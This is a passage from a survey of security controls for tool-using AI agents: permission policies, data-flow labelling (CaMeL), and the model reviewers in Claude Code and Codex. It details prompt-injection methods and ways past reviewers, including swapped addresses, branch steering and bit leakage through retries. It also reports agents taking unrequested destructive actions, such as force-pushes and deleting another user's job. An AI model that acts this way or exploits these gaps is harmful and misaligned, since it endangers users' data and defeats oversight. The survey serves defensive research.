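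Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data for banking, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. The researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so most of the protection must have come from the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

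Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. The agent has permission to book hotels, so such an attack stays within the policy, as a £50 refund to a dishonest customer would. To catch it, a system would have to track where the agent's choice of hotel came from.

### Hiding tools and withdrawing permissions

Progent blocks a tool call after the model proposes it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead keep risky tools off the model's list until the task requires them, and the harness blocks calls to any tool not on the list. They rate a tool's risk by whether people can reverse its effects, whether outsiders can see them, and whether it transfers anything of value. Reading a file is low-risk, moving a calendar event is medium-risk, and sending email or money is high-risk.

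Their software looks for the cheapest sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal. The cost of a sequence is

number of steps + λ × total risk,

where each low-, medium- or high-risk tool adds 0, 1 or 4 to the total risk. With their default setting, λ = 2, a high-risk tool costs as much as eight extra steps, so the software takes a longer, safer route if it can find one. If the route needs a risky tool, the tool stays hidden until a trusted source supplies the authorisation, such as confirmation of an email's recipient.

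Iyer and Babu tested this with a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it was shown the necessary tool. The attack always succeeded when the program was shown all the tools, 25% of the time when it was shown only those on the shortest route, and never when authorisation was also required. Seven language models produced the same rates in the two restricted setups. These results follow almost directly from the design, since a model cannot use a hidden tool and Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks.

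Two of their other tests show where the method can fail. When planted text could forge the authorisation, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time, so the protection depends on what counts as authorisation. The benchmark's standard for this is sometimes weak; for example, the step that reads an email can also supply the approval to delete one. In the other test, with λ set to 0.5, the software blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

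A permission can also outlast its purpose. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from removing access after use. A system may check every call correctly against a permission that should already have ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which gives coding agents temporary permissions. A contract for each task lists the files the agent may use at the start, the ones it may request later, and the events that end each permission.

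In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and finds that a second file needs to change. The contract provides for this, so PORTICO gives the agent a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted kind of access. The handle expires once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any claim by the agent to have finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. When the agent tried to reuse an expired permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that expiry works but does not measure how often agents would try to reuse old permissions in practice. Expiry also cannot make an agent forget what it has already read.

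These controls made some tasks fail. In tests where many tasks needed extra permissions partway through, agents completed 87% of tasks under PORTICO, compared with 97% with full access and 21% when they could not obtain any extra permissions. PORTICO blocked every action that the contracts prohibited, but the tests used the same contracts to define violations, so they could not show whether a contract allowed too much.

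### Who writes the policy, and what happens when it is wrong

Who sets these limits varies by system. A developer writes the refund tool's limits into its code once. MiniScope relies on companies to define OAuth scopes and on users to approve them. A model writes Progent's rules for each task, though an organisation can add fixed rules that the model cannot override. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, two people rated the tools and used the higher rating when they disagreed. PORTICO needs a contract for every task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long one takes to write.

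When a policy is too narrow, the agent cannot finish its task or keeps asking for more access, so someone notices and corrects the policy. A policy that is too broad causes no trouble in ordinary use, so the mistake can go unnoticed until an attack or an error exposes it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of faulty contracts, missing permissions blocked legitimate work, while PORTICO enforced wrong or excessive permissions as if they were correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies and that handwritten policies are error-prone.

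Models also make errors when they write the policies. Zhu and colleagues gave five models an agent's plan and asked them to choose the narrowest scopes. For tasks that involved several services, GPT-5's scopes allowed 12% more operations on average than MiniScope's, and the scopes chosen by Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, allowed more than twice as many. Such errors are compatible with Progent's low attack rates, because an unnecessary permission affects a benchmark score only if one of the benchmark's attacks uses it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that evaluators also measure wrongly refused calls and the burden on users, since a system could stop every attack by refusing everything.

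### Agents that need open-ended tools

The main objection to bounded tools is that many agents cannot work with them. A coding agent needs a shell because nobody knows beforehand which compilers, scripts and test programs a project will require. Even a tool that only runs a project's tests will run whatever code the tests contain, including code the agent has just written. Computer-use agents, which operate a computer by clicking and typing, are harder to restrict because a click in the same place might open a menu or confirm a purchase, depending on what is on the screen. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not work with graphical interfaces, and suggest limiting clicks to certain applications or regions of the screen. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to define permissions for computer-use agents.

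One approach is to examine each shell command before it runs. PORTICO looks for the files, network addresses and software packages that a command would affect, and checks them against the task's contract. If PORTICO cannot classify a command, it refuses to run it or asks for approval. This check covers only what PORTICO can infer from the command, so a sandbox has to limit what a test program does once it has started.

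Another approach is to keep the shell but restrict what it can affect. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which does this for a coding agent with a shell and three file tools. Before the agent sees any of the project's text, CapScope turns a prediction of what the task will need into a limit for the whole task, so text planted in the project cannot influence the limit. The agent can pass some of its authority to sub-agents, but only within that limit. However, the prediction may miss a need that becomes clear only once the agent has read the code.

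Developers can also put the general tools inside a sandbox and use bounded tools for anything that affects the outside world. The agent gets a full shell and a copy of the project, but no valuable credentials. Developers don't need to list everything the shell might do, because any damage stays in a copy they can throw away. To publish code or spend money, the agent has to call a tool that checks that specific operation. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a git proxy checks uploads this way. Harmful code can still pass through the proxy, so someone has to review the code before it runs elsewhere.

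This arrangement does not suit tasks that consist mostly of outside effects. An agent that repairs live servers needs broad power over machines that the company cannot discard, and one that runs errands in a user's browser may have access to every account the user has logged into. The owner can give such an agent a separate account with fewer permissions and end its access when the job is done, but cannot calculate the worst possible loss the way the shop could.

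## Can permissions depend on what the agent has read?

An assistant with access to someone's email might search the inbox, open a web page and send a message during an ordinary task. A harness that checks each call separately may allow all three. But if the page contains planted instructions, the assistant could send the contents of the inbox to a stranger. The danger comes from the order of the calls and the data that passes between them. A rule based only on the current call has to treat the message the same way regardless of what the assistant has read.

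### Counting dangerous properties

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), by the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three properties of an agent that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out

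People who connect tools from different suppliers can assemble this combination without noticing, and sometimes a single tool provides all of it. Willison cites a GitHub connector that could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and publish text in a proposed code change. Even loading an image counts as external communication, because the image's web address can contain stolen text.

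Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three and cannot start a new session with an empty context, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and that a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Meta's conditions are broader than Willison's, so an agent that reads strangers' support tickets and can shut down production servers would break the Rule of Two even if it could not send data out.

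All three of Willison's conditions are necessary for one kind of harm, the theft of private data through prompt injection. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing a prompt injection. The attack fails if the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, cannot read a real inbox, or can write only to trusted recipients.

Other harms need fewer conditions. An overeager agent can delete the only copy of a credentials file without reading anything an attacker wrote, and Meta says that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes. An agent with no private data can still send spam, and one that cannot act on the outside world can still give its user a false answer. Developers may also wrongly believe that a condition is absent. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the attacker's instructions reached Claude Code through the employee using it, whom most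 designs would treat as trusted.

The three conditions together are not sufficient for theft either, because the planted text has to reach the model, the model has to obey it, and the attacker has to be able to receive what the agent sends. The order of events matters too. If the assistant sends its message before it opens the web page, the page cannot have influenced the message, but a count of properties over the whole session does not distinguish this from the reverse order.

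Meta allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent cannot switch back, because its context now holds both text from strangers and private data. This is a simple way to make permissions depend on what the agent has read, but it is crude, because the agent cannot send even a harmless message after the switch. To let harmless messages through, the harness would have to track where the contents of each message came from.

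### Planning before reading

A developer can avoid part of the problem by having the agent decide what to do before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents so that untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action. The most restrictive is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer-service agent built this way could send someone a link to their last order but could not read the order to answer questions about it.

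In plan-then-execute, the model sees the results of its tool calls but cannot change the list of calls in response. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John. A calendar entry planted by an attacker cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the assistant chose the calls and the recipient before it read the calendar. The entry can still change the text of the email.

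The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as an email address, ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

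Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version for large collections of documents. An agent that searches for invoices can give each file to a separate quarantined model, which answers only yes or no. A malicious file can be misclassified as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the other files are classified.

### How CaMeL follows the data

The dual-LLM pattern protects the plan but not the values the plan uses. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains their main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

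CaMeL's privileged model, the planner, sees only this request. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes and returns a value. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

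The interpreter also attaches a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says the label records the value's sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they describe data, whereas a capability in the older sense grants access to a resource. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so `address` carries the label of the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

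Suppose the email policy allows a message if the user typed the recipient's address or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message. In a clean run, the notes contain Bob's real address. The user did not type it, but Bob already has access to the document, so the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to add an order to forward the user's whole inbox. The order never reaches the planner, and the program contains no step that reads the inbox. The order may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools to carry it out.

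The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. A plain dual-LLM system would then send them the document, because the program runs as planned and only the value of `address` has changed. *SPA* (2026) observes that such an attack doesn't need a malicious instruction, since a false bank account number in the right place would work equally well. CaMeL's interpreter checks the new address against the document's permitted readers, does not find it, and blocks the email.

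However, the policy does not stop an attacker from changing the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, in which case Bob receives the wrong file. The policy can also block a legitimate request. If Bob asked for the document because he couldn't access it, neither case applies, and the interpreter has to refuse or ask the user.

Because CaMeL checks each call just before making it, a long task can fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose rules require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner forgets the approval step, CaMeL may analyse the whole alert before its policy blocks the disconnection. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before the first tool call. One of its rules for payments is

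**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

which means that at every point on every path, a payment may not take its recipient or amount from tainted data. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner and asks for a repair. It can also require that something eventually happen, such as the closing of an incident ticket. CaMeLoT approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program, and it leaves checks that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

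### Security and lost usefulness on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for CaMeL's published code, adapted to fit the test software, on all of them. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59, as did Progent, but both let some attacks through.

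Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of this loss comes from the policies. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off, and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
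| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. With the policies off, CaMeL still kept untrusted text away from its planner, which defeated almost every attack. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. CaMeL without policies is therefore still a defended agent. Shi and colleagues' undefended agent fell to 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks, which is a rough baseline for comparison because the models and attacks differed.

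These figures probably understate the value of the policies, since an attacker can get past the planner's isolation by swapping one account number for another. They are also imprecise. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around each completion rate extends about 20 percentage points or more either way, and some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish.

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because of endorsement, which lets the planner declare, before it reads anything, that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular use. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a file, the planner can endorse the account number it will find there. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, Randori's total with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 tasks to 26, still above CaMeL's 18. With a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, it fell from 36 to 30. Randori also enforces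 only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Endorsement also made Randori's two failures possible. Both occurred on a task that told the agent to make the payment described in a text file, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

Some of the lost tasks may be impossible to do safely. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would permit.

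TACIT, another 2026 system, lets the agent read first and plan afterwards (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). The agent writes each step as code in Scala, and a compiler checks the code before it runs. Secret data arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions without side effects. For example, the agent can summarise a secret contract, but the compiler rejects any function that would also write the contract to a file or send it over the network. The wrapper returns the summary as another secret. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials on AgentDojo. In the exception, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Planted text can still influence the code the agent writes, so the system's security depends entirely on the compiler, the library of permitted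 operations and the permissions the developer has granted.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks are also easier to resist than attacks that adapt to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite planted instructions, and its only feedback was whether each version worked. One classifier blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Defences that restrict an agent's actions generally held up better, since they do not need to recognise the attack. This gives some reason to expect CaMeL to resist adapted attacks too, because rewording an instruction does not give the quarantined model a tool.

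### Agents that use a browser

CaMeL needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send an email". A browser agent mostly has clicks and keystrokes, so it must look at the page before it can plan. That page may mix the site's own buttons with reviews and advertisements written by strangers.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, propose replacing clicks with functions for each website, such as one that adds an item to a shopping cart. An agent could then write its whole program before loading a page. They judged that every task in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, could be done this way, and that for 81% of the tasks the finished program would not need to call a language model. These figures assume that the functions exist, but most websites don't offer such a complete set. Piet and colleagues did not measure how well a working agent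 would perform.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Jagielski, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes software that keeps the ordinary web page but hides the parts outsiders can write. The software identifies these parts from the page's underlying structure, without reading the text. The agent sees the rest of the page, and a separate interface with restricted privileges handles the hidden content.

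*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent see everything and click as usual, but checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Adding a login key to a GitLab account, for example, always produces the same kind of request, wherever the button is on the screen. The paper describes a real attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, in which a GitHub issue contained instructions to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News. In a preliminary test, another agent that had lost the ability to navigate directly to Hacker News still reached it by clicking on a search engine result. A rule on requests applies whichever route the agent takes.

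ceLLMate requires each website to publish a list of its requests and what they do. A model then selects the policies that fit the user's task, with more than 94% accuracy in the researchers' tests. The checks blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and added 7.25–15% to response times. ceLLMate does not track where data came from, so if the policy permits comments on GitHub issues, planted text could still lead the agent to put private information in a comment.

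### When a policy cannot decide

CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in them. CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the branch of the program that runs. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, a high balance leaves the variable unchanged and without a secret label, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the interpreter does not track. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether a policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker who cannot influence the planner would struggle to exploit the first gap, but it still makes the guarantee weaker than it appears. Randori runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of mislabelling. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several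 cooperating agents, inherits the gap and leaves the fix to future work.

Even correct labels would not make the data true. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice when it is overdue, an attacker who forges the date can decide whether the payment goes out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering, because untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing branches runs. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) likewise protects the plan of its web agent, Baya, but leaves manipulation of the outcome out of scope. A dishonest seller could still trick such an agent into buying a replica of the watch its user wanted.

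No policy can forbid all influence from untrusted text, since a summary of an email has to depend on the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker gains nothing from its tendency to obey such instructions. By this standard, the defence has not failed if the agent pays a convincing forged invoice, even though the user loses the money, because the imaginary agent would pay it too.

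Planning first also works only if the request says what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that the approach cannot handle tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data, such as following the instructions in an email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests of this kind than on requests that named the action. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs, CaMeL's planner responded to such a request by writing a program that read instructions from a file and called whichever tool each one named. With the policies off, an attacker could control the agent by controlling the file.

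Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation of CaMeL. An office assistant would need rules about who may receive which documents, and those rules would change as people joined and left projects. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage this, and says he has trouble with such policies himself after two decades of work on application security.

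When no rule determines whether to allow an action, as with the document Bob could not yet read, the system can ask the user, but users may not read these prompts if they appear often. CaMeL's labels could make the prompts more informative. For example, a prompt could show that the address came from notes other people can edit, and that its owner does not yet have access to the document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracing data in this way may help people check an agent's actions more efficiently.

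## How is each tool call judged before it runs?

A coding agent with a shell proposes many commands that no policy anticipated, too many for the user to approve one by one. Claude Code and Codex therefore judge tool calls in two steps. Fixed rules decide the calls that a program can assess from their wording or the files they touch. A model reviewer, which is a separate model call, allows or blocks the rest in place of a person.

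### Rules before judgement

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model reviewer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed series of checks, in which the first one that applies decides the outcome. Claude Code starts with the user's own rules, which can deny an action, allow it, or require Claude Code to ask the user. It then permits almost all read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, as do changes to certain protected files, even if an allow rule covers them.

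Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The developer has written one rule that allows the test command and another that blocks any upload to the shared copy of the code. The agent reads the test, edits a source file and runs the test again, all without review. If it tries to upload the fix, the second rule stops it, also without review. But if it tries to delete a folder elsewhere on the disk, no rule applies and the reviewer has to decide.

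Skipping review for project edits keeps routine coding fast. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that developers can check these edits later through version control, which records a project's earlier versions. Checking later is enough only if the edit does no harm before then.

In Codex, the sandbox determines whether most commands need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that commands the sandbox permits run without review. Prefix rules, which match the first words of a command, can let chosen commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses these rules to let its engineers' agents list and view proposed code changes on GitHub and inspect servers without altering them.

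### Why a rule for "python" permits nearly everything

A prefix rule works well if the first words of a command determine what it can do. They don't for interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby, which run whatever code they receive. That code can delete files, open network connections or start other programs, including programs that a deny rule would have stopped if the agent had called them directly. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" therefore permits almost anything the user's account can do.

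People write these rules because they are tired of approving harmless scripts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed all commands that start with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with no restrictions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters.

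Auto mode ignores broad allow rules while it is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. It also ignores rules that allow package-manager commands to run a project's scripts. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete. In Codex, broad rules still apply and let commands run outside the sandbox without review, so OpenAI advises users to allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

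Even careful rules can't express most of the security instructions that developers give an agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that developers write for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested the true share was much lower. A permission rule can match a command, a file path or an internet domain, but it can't inspect content, so no rule can enforce "never commit secrets".

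The text of a command may not reveal its effect either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions from a project file called a Makefile. In one project, "clean" deletes only files that the compiler can recreate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. A rule based only on the command's text has to treat both projects alike.

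### The classifier in auto mode

Auto mode's reviewer is a classifier, a model instructed to sort actions into allowed and blocked. It originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Its instructions are a fixed template and three parts that users can edit: a description of the trusted environment, a list of actions to block and a list of exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote copies of the project that the user had already set up. It may therefore treat an upload to a company's own storage as a leak until the company adds that storage to the trusted list.

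Under the template, the classifier should judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should consider the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier should treat them as one action. The default rules block, among other things, irreversible deletion, leaks of internal data, changes that weaken security, and releases to live systems.

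The classifier then considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job may have belonged to someone else.

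A review has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier answers with a single yes or no, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. Actions it allows run immediately. If it blocks an action, it receives the same material again and reasons step by step before answering. This second stage clears false alarms. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code seldom needs the longer reasoning.

A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to any that look like prompt injections. Auto mode also has checks for sub-agents, which take on part of another agent's task. An order from the main agent looks to a sub-agent's reviewer like a request from the user, even if the user never wanted it. The classifier therefore checks the order when the main agent gives it, then reviews the sub-agent's actions and its final report.

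### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review covers only escalation requests, in which an agent asks to do something its sandbox does not permit, such as running a command outside the sandbox, contacting a blocked host, editing a file outside the workspace or opening a new website. Codex normally asks the user to decide, but with Auto-review on, a second Codex agent decides instead. Its approval does not change the sandbox's settings. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate reviewer because the main agent is trying to finish a task and may treat approval as an obstacle.

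Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280, and the other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times. They warn that the proportions depend on the work and on how the user has configured the sandbox. They also don't say how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, so the figures measure how much Auto-review reduces interruptions but not how safe it is.

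A mistake by either reviewer can have serious consequences, but fewer actions carry that risk in Codex, because its sandbox still limits whatever runs without review. Users can run Claude Code's sandbox alongside auto mode. Without the sandbox, a shell command that the classifier wrongly allows runs with all of the user's access.

### What each reviewer sees

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| :- | :- | :- |
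| What it reviews | Actions that no earlier check settled | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only ones | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Tool results | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Other information | CLAUDE.md and some facts that Claude Code looks up | Anything it finds through its own read-only checks |

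Neither reviewer receives the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic also removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input, because an agent might argue that the user had already approved an action or that a file was its own to delete. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. Suppose the agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and tries to do so. The classifier does not receive the file's contents, so they cannot influence its decision. It can still detect that the user never asked for passwords to go to an outside site.

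In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

But without tool results, the classifier may lack facts it needs. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The Makefile poses a similar problem, because the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has only read. Auto-review could check the job name against the tool results or look it up, but it wouldn't help with the Makefile, because deleting files in the workspace usually requires no escalation request.

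Because Auto-review receives more information, an attacker has more ways to influence it. Tool results can carry planted text into the reviewer's input, and the agent's own updates can make a risky action look routine. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems testing Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands, but do not say whether tool results were responsible.

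Anthropic has since given its classifier more facts without showing it raw tool results. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes and tells the classifier what it found. Before an upload, it also checks whether the destination is public or private. The harness collects these facts, so the agent cannot slant them. The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, so whoever writes that file has some influence over its decisions.

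### Accuracy on the developers' own tests

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured both for the original version of auto mode.

| Test set | Size | First stage only | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
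| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it also missed dangerous actions more often. For overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage can only release actions that the quick first stage blocked, so it must have caused the whole increase. More than half of the final misses were therefore actions that the first stage had blocked.

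Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample has only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is larger, but Anthropic generated it, so the attempts may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

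Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer blocks. Auto-review's recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletion and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%. They say Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated the harm as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They do not give the sizes of these test sets.

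Auto-review was tested for false alarms on escalation requests that OpenAI employees had made in March 2026 and users had approved. It approved 99.1% of them. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since users sometimes approve requests they should not.

These results don't show which product is better. Anthropic's 17% was measured on real mistakes and OpenAI's 9.7% on invented ones. The two reviewers judge different actions, since Auto-review covers only requests to go outside a sandbox, while auto mode also covers shell commands that stay inside the project.

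### Mistaking related consent for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger that the agent would delete something or change a shared system, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the version on the server and can destroy other people's work. The user asked for a clean-up but did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one.

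This may explain why the second stage releases so many dangerous actions, because longer reasoning gives the classifier more chances to find something that resembles approval. Anthropic does not say which stage made the error. It tried rewriting the instructions to correct the problem, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

The later documentation defines consent more narrowly. To lift a block, a user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't specify which branch the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it should continue to apply. The classifier also has to enforce restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation for each check, so a restriction is lost if Claude Code shortens the transcript and drops that message.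 Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

In August 2026, Anthropic described "hard denies", actions that the classifier should block even if the user asks for them. They cover sending code or secrets to outsiders, and organisations can add others. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identifies consent as an open problem for anyone who builds such reviewers. An agent may work for hours or days after the user's last message, and the longer it works, the less likely it is that the user foresaw the action it now proposes. Apollo also asks when a reviewer should step in. If an agent adds a harmful line to a program, the reviewer could block the edit, or wait until the agent runs or publishes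 the program. Blocking early causes more false alarms, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm.

### After a refusal

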